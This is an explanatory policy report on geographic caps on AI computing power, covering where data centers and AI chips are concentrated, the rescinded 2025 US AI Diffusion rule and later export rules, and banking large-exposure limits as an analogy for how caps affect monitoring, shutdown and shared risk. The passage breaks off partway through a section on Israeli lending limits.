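# Geographic caps on AI computing power and their effect on oversight and shutdown

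## Data centers, computing power and what a geographic cap limits

A geographic cap limits the amount, or the share, of AI computing power that companies may place in one country or region. Companies build and run AI systems using computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialized chips in large buildings called data centers. For decades, a similar kind of rule has limited how much banks may lend to one borrower. The United States included country caps on AI chips in an export rule in January 2025 but dropped them that May, before companies had to comply. No such cap has been in force long enough to measure its effects, so much of the case for or against caps rests on analogy and on how data centers work.

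Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists several concerns about American AI infrastructure abroad: a foreign government could compel a company to hand over data, a host state could use its control over expensive facilities as leverage in a dispute, and a war could destroy the buildings. A government might want a cap because it would limit the damage from any one of these events. Whether a cap would also make AI systems easier to oversee or switch off is a separate question.

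### What a data center holds

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, counts a group of neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they run AI chips and share a hardware owner or facility operator. As a rule of thumb, neighboring means less than 10 km apart. Meta and Microsoft mostly use Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), while Google and Amazon install chips of their own design. Network equipment lets thousands of chips work on one job. The chips also need transformers, generators and cooling equipment, which are a weak point. An attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling.

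Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 rates about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is a rough guide to useful work, since some chips suit some jobs better than others. The largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of that, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

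A modern AI model is a neural network, which amounts to a very long list of numbers called weights. The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, they run data through the network, measure how far its output falls short, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In inference, they use the fixed weights to answer requests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model and notes that developers usually gather the chips for it in large data centers, because communication over distance wastes time.

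Inference that answers people in real time works better near its users, since distance adds delay. Training has no users waiting for replies, so an operator can put it wherever land and electricity are available. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found a version of this split in a census of public cloud services from October 2023. They sorted countries into a "North" whose chips suited training, a "South" whose older chips suited running finished models, and a "desert" with no public cloud AI compute.

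Operators may use the same data center for experiments, training and inference, and the mix changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other, after giving research and training the larger share in 2024. A cap on chips in a country therefore limits both kinds of use together, unless it comes with some way of checking what the chips are doing.

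Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them could just about hold the model. Serving many users would take thousands more chips, with each group running the same file. Training may occupy a huge site for months, but someone who copies the file needs only suitable software and enough chips to run it, and those chips can be in any country.

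This difference is why governments take an interest in chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control, because one person's use doesn't reduce another's, whereas a chip is a physical object that a government can keep from someone. They also concede that some narrow models could be dangerous while needing little compute. A geographic cap restricts chips but doesn't limit where a trained model's file can go.

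### Where the compute is now

The most quoted figure for the American share dates from May 2025, when almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and domestic production data for a newer estimate, reported in October 2026, that 72 percent of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

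The older figure of 75 percent describes a set of known clusters at one date, and the newer figure of 72 percent adds up several years of deliveries, so the difference between them does not show a decline. If anything, the American share is rising. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 何 (2026), reporting on the October release from Taipei, put the US share of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent.

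The amount of AI compute added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that pace, roughly three fifths of all the AI compute ever delivered arrived within the past twelve months. A country's share can therefore change a great deal in a year or two even if no existing chips move, and a cap that applied only to new deliveries would soon cover most of the total.

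Europe has about 5 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the one site Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

China's share of world computing power depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of compute by region, puts it at around 5 percent in H100-equivalents and 11.5 percent in gigawatts of electric power. The second figure is higher because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. 何 reports a share of about 18 percent by number of chips. If an international agreement capped every country but one at 10 percent of world compute, China would be well under the limit by the first measure and over it by the other two. Smuggling makes the share harder to measure. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled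 chips, and its separate median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

Figures by company are harder to interpret, since one company may own the chips, another may run the data center and a third may use the compute. The operator is often the one that matters for shutdown, because its staff can shut down the machines. Ownership figures are the closest available substitute for figures by operator. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter.

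The best-known AI developers mostly rent their computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, by Epoch AI's median estimates, and they owned very little of it. SpaceX, which built its data centers for its own models, now rents some capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI also points out that a good deal of compute is not used by the top AI developers.

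### Four meanings of "concentrated"

People who call AI compute concentrated may have any of four things in mind.

Concentration in AI can mean four things. The first is that a few *sites* hold much of the computing power. In September 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute between them. The second is that the computing power sits in a few *host states*, the countries where the data centers stand. The third is that it belongs to a few *operators*, and ownership figures suggest that this kind of concentration is high and growing. The fourth is that there are few *copies* of a given model, meaning few places that hold a full set of its weights. Copies are the hardest to count because developers have good security reasons not to disclose where they store weights. For an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the file for anyone to download,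 the number of copies has no limit. That can matter for safety. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

These measures can rank countries differently. In the 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, China had 27 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers) that offered GPUs, and the United States had 22. But eight of the American regions offered the H100, then the best chip available, and none of the Chinese regions did. The census did not record how many chips each region had, though the experts the researchers interviewed thought American regions probably had more of any given type.

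A hypothetical example shows how a cap affects each measure. An operator runs ten data centers of equal size, nine in country A and one in country B, and keeps a copy of its model at each. Country A's government then caps the share of the operator's compute in A at half. The operator closes four sites in A, deletes their copies of the model, and opens four sites of the same size in B.

| Measure | Before the cap | After the cap |
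|---|---|---|
| Host states | 90% in A, 10% in B | 50% in A, 50% in B |
| Sites | 10, equal in size | 10, equal in size |
| Operators | 1 | 1 |
| Copies of the weights | 10 | 10 |

Economists often put a number on concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one party's fraction of the total. The index equals 1 when one party has everything and falls to 1/n when n parties have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. For the two countries in the example, the index is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 before the cap and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 after it, which is the lowest possible value for two countries. However, the same company still controls every chip, and a thief could still steal the weights from any of ten places.

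The operator could also have complied while increasing concentration across sites, by putting all of its new half into a single campus in B. The index for the two countries would still fall to 0.50, but the index across sites would rise from 0.10 to 0.30, because one campus would hold as much as the five remaining sites in A combined. This is a realistic choice. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so operators evidently see advantages in size, and a cap on countries gives them no reason to build smaller.

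### Monitoring, shutdown and incident response

Oversight is also a word for several jobs, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

*Monitoring* means finding out where large amounts of compute are, who is using them and for what. Sastry and colleagues call a similar idea *visibility*, the ability to track and assess how people develop and use advanced AI. Monitoring changes nothing by itself, because an inspector can know exactly what is happening in a building and have no power to stop it.

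*Shutdown* means stopping a training run or a model in use, and keeping it stopped. Cutting power to a building stops whatever is running there, but keeping it stopped is harder, because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can start the model again somewhere else. Keeping it stopped also takes legal authority, which is largely territorial. Lehdonvirta and colleagues observe that a state can write laws about computers abroad, but enforcing them is difficult and other states may contest the attempt.

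In *incident response*, operators and authorities find the cause of a problem, contain the damage and restore the services that people depend on. The cause may be a misbehaving model, a power failure or an attack. When Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, the models running there were not at fault, and the task was to restore service.

An arrangement that helps with one of these jobs can hinder another. A spare copy of a model in a second country is very useful after a drone strike, but an authority trying to shut the model down must also find that copy, under a government that may not cooperate. Having fewer sites is not always better for control either, because anyone who seizes or disables a very large site gains or removes a great deal of computing power at once. Whether dispersing compute is good for oversight therefore depends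 on what is being spread out (sites, host states, operators or copies) and which of the three jobs has to be done. A geographic cap directly affects only the spread across host states, and its effect on sites, operators and copies depends on how companies choose to comply.

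## How a country cap works: the US rules and their arithmetic

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It set numerical limits on how many advanced AI chips could go to most countries. The best-known limit is a quota of about 50,000 chips per country, but a country could have received many times that number under the rule's several other caps.

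An American agency can regulate chips in Malaysia or Brazil because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American technology at some stage. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American software or tools can fall under American export law wherever it goes. The AI Diffusion rule extended this reach to chips bound for any country and required a license to export them. It then waived much of that requirement through exceptions and standing approvals, and the caps limited how much could be exported under them.

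The bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing a TPP figure by 15,800 gives very nearly the number of H100-equivalents. The regulation's figure of 790 million TPP was converted this way to "50,000 advanced GPUs" in the summary the White House released with it.

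### Three groups of countries

The allied group was the United States and eighteen others: twelve countries in western and northern Europe, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips for use there without a license, once they had certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent out enough of them for an outsider to train a frontier model. The existing controls still applied to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the bureau would by default refuse their license applications.

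The caps applied to all other countries, a middle group that included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, the Gulf states and most of the European Union. Ten of the EU's 27 members were on the allied list, but Poland, Austria and Portugal were not.

The buyer's nationality mattered as well as the location of the chips. A German data center with a Chinese parent company counted as Chinese.

### The company shares

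A company based in the allied group could apply to become a Universal Validated End User. This status replaced separate licenses with one permission to build data centers anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security required the company to keep no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

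For an American company that owns 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, the limits come to this:

| Location | Largest share | Largest amount |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Outside the allied group | 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one country outside the allied group | 7% | 70,000 |

The company needs at least four countries to use its full allowance of 250,000, because three countries with 70,000 each hold only 210,000. It might put 70,000 in each of three countries and 40,000 in a fourth. It could not put all 250,000 on one campus in the United Arab Emirates, however well it guarded the site.

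Because the limits are shares, they grow with the company. Call the number of chips in the allied group, including the United States, A, and the number outside it O. The 25 percent limit is then

O ≤ 0.25 × (A + O), which simplifies to O ≤ A/3.

For every three chips the company adds in the allied group, it can add one outside. A company that has 750,000 chips inside and 250,000 outside, and wants 30,000 more outside, must also add 90,000 inside. Under the 7 percent limit, the company can have about one chip in a particular country for every 13 it owns elsewhere.

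If the company retires 30,000 old chips in Virginia, its allowance outside the allied group also falls, by 10,000. The conditions barred companies from transferring or installing chips beyond their permitted share, but did not cover a company whose actual share outside the group rose because it had retired chips at home.

Most of these limits pushed toward concentration. An American company that kept all its chips in Ohio would have complied with all three. Only the 7 percent limit spread compute among the middle group, and it affected at most a quarter of the company's chips. A company that must keep half its chips in one country can never score below 0.25 on the Herfindahl index across host states, since that country alone contributes 0.5². The rule capped how much compute could leave the United States and its allies, but it would not have limited how much a company kept in one place at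 home.

The 7 percent was also a share of each company's own chips, so the rule set no fixed limit on the total in any one country. Five companies with a million chips each could have put 350,000 in the same place. If the five largest owners, who hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, had all put 7 percent of their chips in one country, that country would have had about 5 percent of the world's total, roughly what Europe has now. Companies that each stayed under 7 percent could not together exceed 7 percent of their combined chips, but that limit would have risen as the companies grew, and chips from other buyers would have added to the country's total.

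The bureau counted chips toward their owner's total, along with any chips held by the owner's parent companies and subsidiaries. If a different company operated the chips, it also needed approved status. A customer who only rented chips did not have to count them. The share limits would therefore have constrained the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, but largely not the developers. One developer could have rented 70,000 chips from each of five owners in a single country and run one model on all 350,000.

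But it could not have trained its next frontier model on them. Approved companies needed special permission to train a closed-weight model with more than 10²⁶ operations outside the allied group, or to rent out chips for such training to a company based outside it. The rule did not restrict inference, or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that used no more than a quarter of the original training operations. The rule limited both the number of chips and their use, and the limit on use is much harder to enforce from shipping records.

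### The national quota and what it left out

Companies without approved status had to apply for ordinary licenses, which were subject to a quota for each country in the middle group of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security would presume approval until a country reached its quota and refuse applications after that. The quota applied to the stock of chips in a country, so a chip that broke or left made room for another. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count. Applicants had to attach a firm purchase order, and most licenses would have expired after a year, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's quota without using it.

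A government could get its quota raised to as much as 100,000 chips by giving the United States security assurances. The White House described agreements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with America's. The list of countries that had given such assurances was blank when the rule came out.

Chips bought by approved companies did not count against the host country's quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains this with an imaginary company, ABC. Before ABC is approved, every chip it buys under license uses up some of the quota. After the bureau approves it, ABC no longer needs licenses, and its chips count only against its own allowance.

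Besides the universal status for allied companies, the bureau offered a national status, which a company based anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries could seek one country at a time. Each approved company had a separate allowance in each country, which rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. A country could have several such companies. National status also depended on an arrangement between the host government and the US government, which either side could cancel.

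The bureau chose these figures to keep an approved national operator about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models. That meant forecasting three years ahead, and by one rough test the forecast was too low. The allowance for the last quarter of 2026 is about 270,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth the size of Colossus 2. Because the record for a single site doubles every seven months, an operator at that limit would be about 17 months behind. The comparison is loose, since a company may not use its whole site for one training run, but the fixed schedule would have become tighter each quarter without any decision to tighten it.

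Small orders were also exempt. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license and without counting toward the quota. The White House wrote that the overwhelming majority of orders were of this size, many of them from universities and hospitals. The bureau counted all subsidiaries of one parent as a single buyer, so a company could not get a larger exemption by creating more subsidiaries. However, thirty unrelated buyers could have brought in 51,000 chips in a year, slightly more than the three-year national quota.

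Suppose that in 2027 a country in the middle group has used its ordinary quota, hosts two approved national operators, has attracted five allied companies with a million chips each, and has twenty small buyers. If all of them buy as much as they can, the country ends up with this:

| Route | Limit | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licenses | 50,000 per country | 50,000 |
| Two approved national operators | 320,000 per company per country | 640,000 |
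| Five approved allied companies | 7% of each company's chips | 350,000 |
| Twenty small buyers, in one year | 1,700 per buyer per year | 34,000 |
| Total | No limit | 1,074,000 |

The quota covered less than 5 percent of the total. It was the default for buyers who had not joined the approval scheme, and the bureau wrote that it would encourage them to join.

It is unclear how the caps applied to allied companies that had no approved status. Perkins Coie's legal guide, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, interprets the rule as giving their license applications a presumption of approval, even for chips bound for the middle group. But in the bureau's own example, chips licensed to an unapproved company count against the host country's quota. If both readings are right, an unapproved American company could have used up Thailand's quota and kept buying while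 Thai companies faced refusals.

### What the caps were for

The main purpose was to keep advanced chips and models away from China and other embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and argued that every export, even to a close ally, carries some risk of theft or diversion. A cap limits how many chips can be stolen or diverted from a country with weak enforcement.

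The administration also wanted to preserve the American lead. In its summary, the White House wrote of "keeping frontier training at home" and of making sure that the world's AI runs on "American rails." These aims conflict, because the second requires American companies to build abroad. The bureau acknowledged that developers might need large clusters overseas to stay ahead, and it set the share limits as a compromise.

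The list also mentions safety briefly. The bureau expected that spreading AI in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop mitigations before the strongest weights and largest clusters reached the rest of the world. Nothing in the rule slowed development inside the United States, so any extra time would have come after an American company had built a model and before its weights spread abroad. That delay would help with theft and misuse by foreigners, but much less with a model that is dangerous to its own developer.

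One purpose of the rules was monitoring. The bureau wrote that a worldwide license requirement would let the US government see where advanced chips were, who used them and for what. Universal companies had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving them between countries. All approved companies had to report the chips at each facility twice a year, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. National operators also had to submit customer lists and show that they could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

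This information would have been useful, but it would have gone to the US government, and the rule gave host states no right to any of it. Much of it would have come from the licensing and approval system rather than the caps. The bureau could have required the same reports from a company with no limit on its share, although it needed accurate counts to enforce the limits it did set.

Shutdown was not among the rules' purposes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions for approved companies included no power to order a training run or a model to stop. A company that broke the conditions could lose its approved status, its chip allocation or its future licenses, and might face other penalties under American law, but none of this would switch off chips that were already running. One security condition could even have hindered a shutdown, because it required approved companies to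 have procedures to "prevent seizure of chips." The bureau presumably had thieves and hostile governments in mind, but the procedures would also have applied to a host state that tried to close a data center by taking its chips.

### Objections and rescission

The uniform quota was an obvious target for critics. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's guide, noted that every country got the same allocation, whatever its size. That works out at roughly one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg. The separate allowances partly answer this objection, since India's large operators could have applied for national status. But they needed an arrangement with the United States to do so, which meant a large country had to negotiate for computing power that a small one could get by default.

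The paperwork also drew complaints, because a worldwide license requirement makes every seller work out which exception applies, even for a sale to Canada. The bureau expected only about 800 additional submissions, and it had exempted small orders. But companies seeking approved status had to meet security standards normally used for sensitive government systems, arrange yearly outside assessments and vet everyone with access to the building. Those demands are reasonable for a company that stores frontier model weights but look excessive for a regional cloud provider that runs older open-weight models.

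The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American trade group for chip makers, was among the objectors. In its April comments, it accepted that export controls are an important tool for national security but objected to how far this rule went. A quota on American chips gives any buyer who has used it up a reason to look for another supplier, and the United States has no control over chips that contain no American technology. The strength of this objection depends on how good the alternatives are and how many of them China can make. In early 2025 a buyer who wanted 100,000 chips of H100 quality had few other suppliers, but a quota fixed through 2027 relied on this remaining true.

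Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. On May 13 the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officers not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The decision followed protests from industry and American allies. Nobody therefore knows whether companies would have spread their chips over four countries, moved them to allied ones or built more at home.

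The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for a year and a half after the policy ended. In August 2026 CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, still showed the share limits there, though they had no practical effect. The bureau formally removed most of the rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception for companies that manufacture or store chips.

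### The rules since then

The Bureau of Industry and Security has issued the promised replacement in parts. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on selling China chips in roughly the class of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. Instead of presuming refusal, it agreed to consider applications case by case if the seller met certain conditions. One condition capped shipments of a given product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers. One chip could go to China for every two sold in the US, so China could receive at most a third of the two countries' combined purchases. This is the nearest thing to a country cap in the later rules, but it covers only one class of chip and depends on American sales rather than on how much compute China already has.

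The second piece took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

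Part of the BIS interim final rule now requires sellers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because officials see a risk that the chips will end up in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement excludes qualifying buyers with American headquarters, though the seller must report those sales. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without this license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The rule sets no quota for any of the five countries. If it affects the concentration of computing power, it will most likely affect which companies operate the chips, by giving American ones an advantage.

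The other part addresses a gap in any cap on where chips are located. A Chinese company that can't import chips can still rent them in a data center in Malaysia and send its work over the internet. The new rule requires a license to supply chips when the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, a small number for a modern data center. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers chips that a data center first bought for another purpose and later turned over to these companies.

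The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of linked data centers that share resources and balance work among themselves as one system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether the government might count them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. On the face of it, an operator could provide 7,500 H100s without a license by spreading them evenly across ten unlinked sites, but would need a license to provide them all from one site. This gives operators a modest reason to scatter their chips, and enforcing the rule then requires finding out which sites are really separate.

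Data centers that have already sold more than the threshold to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that don't may face restrictions on future exports, a threat the AI Diffusion rule also relied on.

A cap sets an amount that a company may not exceed. Under a licensing rule, officials decide each case, and any number in the rule may only determine when a company has to ask. Sorted this way, the American measures look like this:

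| Measure | Kind | At the stated number |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares of 25%, 7% and 50% (2025, never enforced) | Cap | The company may place no more chips |
| National quota of 50,000 (2025, never enforced) | Cap within a licensing system | Officials switch from approval to refusal |
| Approved national operators, up to 320,000 (2025, never enforced) | Cap | The company may install no more chips in that country |
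| Small orders of up to 1,700 a year (2025, never enforced) | Exemption | The buyer needs a license or approved status |
| H200-class sales to China (January 2026) | Cap within a licensing system | Sales may not exceed half of US volume |
| Chips for five countries (November 2026) | Licensing | No number |
| Remote access above 12 million TPP (November 2026) | Licensing | The seller must apply for a license |

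Officials can turn licensing into a cap by refusing every application after some point, but they don't have to disclose that point. Under the 2025 rule, a Thai company planning a data center with 60,000 H100s could have worked out that an ordinary license would not cover the project and that it needed national status, but under the November 2026 rule the company has to apply and wait for an answer.

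## Limits on large exposures in banking and the shared risks they create

Banks have worked under enforced numerical limits for decades, so their experience provides a kind of evidence that the AI Diffusion rule never produced. A large-exposure limit caps how much a bank may have at stake with one borrower, as a share of the bank's capital. Such limits make it harder for one bad loan to bring down a bank. They also lead some large borrowers to borrow from several banks, which then depend on the same companies. It is much less certain how much danger this shared dependence adds.

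### The Basel standard

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and regulators agree on standards for national authorities to adopt, first proposed rules on large exposures in 1991. It finished the current standard in 2014, and the standard took effect in 2019. When the International Monetary Fund surveyed 97 countries in 2013, 86 already had limits on large exposures.

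Banks measure exposures against Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. An exposure counts as large once it reaches 10 percent of Tier 1 capital, and the bank must report it to its supervisor. The upper limit is 25 percent. For a bank with €4 billion of Tier 1 capital, reporting starts at €400 million and the limit is €1 billion. Bonds, shares and derivatives count as well as loans. A bank may subtract eligible collateral and guarantees from an exposure when applying the 25 percent limit, but not when applying the 10 percent threshold. Every bank must also report its 20 largest exposures, even if none reaches 10 percent.

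*Challenges in supervising banks' large exposures* (Pozdyshev, Svoronos and van Zyl, 2023) describes two aims of limits on large exposures. The main aim is to prevent any single default from endangering a bank's survival. Ordinary capital requirements don't ensure this, because regulators calculate them as if every bank's loans were fully diversified. A bank with a thousand loans of €1 million can therefore face about the same requirement as a bank with one loan of €1 billion to a similar company. The other aim is to stop trouble at one of the largest global banks from spreading to the rest.

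If a borrower at the limit defaults and repays nothing, the bank loses a quarter of its Tier 1 capital. The bank may have to raise money quickly, but it is still solvent. Four such defaults would use up all its Tier 1 capital. The Basel standard does not limit how many large exposures a bank may have, though a country can add its own rule. The Bank of Israel, for example, caps the total of a bank's large exposures at 120 percent of Tier 1 capital.

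A company could easily avoid a per-borrower limit by borrowing through ten subsidiaries if each one counted separately. Banks therefore have to add up their exposures to connected borrowers, meaning borrowers so closely tied that if one failed, the others very likely would too. The tie may be control, as when one company owns another, or economic dependence, as when a parts maker sells everything it makes to one car company. Control is usually easy to establish from ownership records, but establishing dependence takes judgment, and Pozdyshev and colleagues count it among the hardest parts of the standard to supervise.

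The large exposures standard exempts claims on governments and does not cap exposure to a country, a region or an industry. Supervisors deal with those concentrations separately, often one bank at a time. The standard is the best-studied banking limit, but it applies to borrowers rather than places, so it is a loose analogy for a geographic cap on compute.

### What Archegos's lenders missed

Archegos Capital Management, a private firm that invested the fortune of a former hedge fund manager, used total return swaps to make large bets on a small number of American and Chinese technology companies. In these contracts, a bank pays its client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss. The client takes on the risk of owning the share without appearing as its owner, and the bank typically buys the share to cover any gain it owes the client.

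Archegos had swaps with several banks on the shares of the same few companies, and no bank knew how large Archegos's positions with the others were. When the share prices fell in March 2021, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for more collateral. The banks lost money, and Credit Suisse alone lost $5.5 billion.

Credit Suisse was responsible for much of that loss. According to Pozdyshev and colleagues, it ignored Archegos's persistent breaches of its limits and took too little collateral. A bank that enforced its own limits could have protected itself without knowing about its competitors' exposures. But even perfect compliance at every bank would not have revealed how much a client owed all the banks together. If ten banks each have $10 billion of Tier 1 capital, one client can owe each of them $2.5 billion, or $25 billion in total, without any bank exceeding the limit. The AI Diffusion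 rule's 7 percent limit on each company would have left the same gap.

A supervisor can find a borrower's total debt by adding up the banks' reports, if all the lenders report to it and describe the borrower in the same way. Several countries are considering or developing automated tools to compare the groups of connected borrowers that different banks declare. The total is harder to find for an international borrower, because its lenders may report to different authorities, each of which may see only part of the debt.

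### When diversified banks fail together

Archegos's banks had a common exposure, which is a risk that several institutions share because they depend on the same borrower, asset or place. Spreading a risk across banks can make them more or less likely to fail together, depending on how large a loss each can survive.

If two banks each hold a different asset, both banks fail only when both assets become worthless. If each asset has a 0.1 probability of becoming worthless, independently of the other, the probability that both banks fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

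Now suppose each bank holds half of each asset, and that losing half its investments ruins a bank. If either asset fails, both banks fail. The probability that neither asset fails is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so both banks fail with probability 0.19. Diversification has made a joint failure 19 times as likely. Each bank is also more likely to fail, because the failure of either asset is now enough to ruin it.

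If the banks instead have enough capital to survive losing half their holdings, they fail only when both assets do, which has a probability of 0.01. Joint failure is no more likely than when each bank held one asset, and each bank's risk of failure has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

| Arrangement | A given bank fails | At least one bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds one asset | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
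| Each holds half of both, and losing half is fatal | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Each holds half of both, and losing half is survivable | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Diversification has a more awkward effect when assets lose only part of their value, as real assets usually do. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises*, showed that it can make every bank safer while making a joint failure more likely. The example reproduces this result if each asset can lose any fraction of its value between 0 and 1, with all fractions equally likely, and a bank fails when it loses more than 0.9 of its investments. A bank with one asset still fails with probability 0.1, and two such banks holding different assets fail together with probability 0.01. If both banks instead hold half of each asset, they fail together when the two losses add up to more than 1.8. The probability of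 that is (2 − 1.8)² / 2 = 0.02, which is a fifth of each bank's original risk of failure but twice the original risk of losing both.

Suppose one asset loses 85% of its value and another loses 97%. If two banks each hold one of the assets, only the bank holding the asset that lost 97% fails. If each bank instead holds half of each asset, both lose 91% and both fail.

Whether the trade is good depends on how much worse it is to lose both banks than to lose one. With separate assets, exactly one bank fails with probability 0.18 and both fail with probability 0.01. With shared assets, one never fails alone and both fail with probability 0.02. If a single failure does 1 unit of damage and a double failure does k units, the expected damage is 0.18 + 0.01k with separate assets and 0.02k with shared assets. These are equal when k is 18, so sharing is better unless a double failure does more than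 18 times the damage of a single one. A double failure is unlikely to be that much worse for two small banks, but it might be for the two largest banks in a country.

*Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) proposed a partial solution. Its models have more banks and more assets, so the banks can all diversify without holding the same mixture. A regulator who cares most about multiple failures would want banks to diversify in different ways. A large-exposure limit gives them no reason to do so, because it restricts how much a bank lends to one borrower regardless of who else lends to that borrower.

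When a single borrower fails, the 25 percent limit at least keeps the loss survivable, as in the safer version of the example. Common exposure is more dangerous when several shared borrowers fail in the same recession, or when one bank's response to trouble hurts the others. The Bank of Israel's December 2017 stability report describes how asset sales can do this. A bank in trouble sells assets quickly, their price falls, other banks that own the same assets take losses, and some of them have to sell too. Borrowers can also spread a cash shortage between banks. Cappelletti and Mistrulli (2017) studied companies with credit lines at more than one bank. If a bank that is short of cash calls in its loans, these companies may repay by drawing on their credit lines at other banks, leaving those banks with less cash.

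### Israeli borrowers near a limit

Israel has unusually good data on whether exposure limits push borrowers toward more banks. Israeli rules limited a bank's exposure to a single borrower to 15 percent of the bank's capital, and its exposure to a connected group of borrowers to 25 percent (30 percent before 2012). They also limited lending to any one industry to 20 percent of the bank's total credit.

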